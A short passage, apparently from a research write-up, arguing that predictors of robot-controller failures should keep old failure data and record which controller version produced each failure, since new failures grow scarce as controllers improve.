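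A predictor that learns from new failures needs the controller to keep failing. Every real task in these tests had at least seven failures in a few dozen recorded attempts. But if a controller fails once in 100 attempts, collecting 100 new failures takes about 10,000 attempts, and if retraining cuts its failure rate to a tenth, it takes about 100,000. Engineers may well release another version before then. Keeping the old failures and recording which version produced each one, as Uesato and colleagues did, therefore makes sense. The robot arm results also support keeping old data, since training a new predictor from scratch after the switch did worse than adjusting the existing one.
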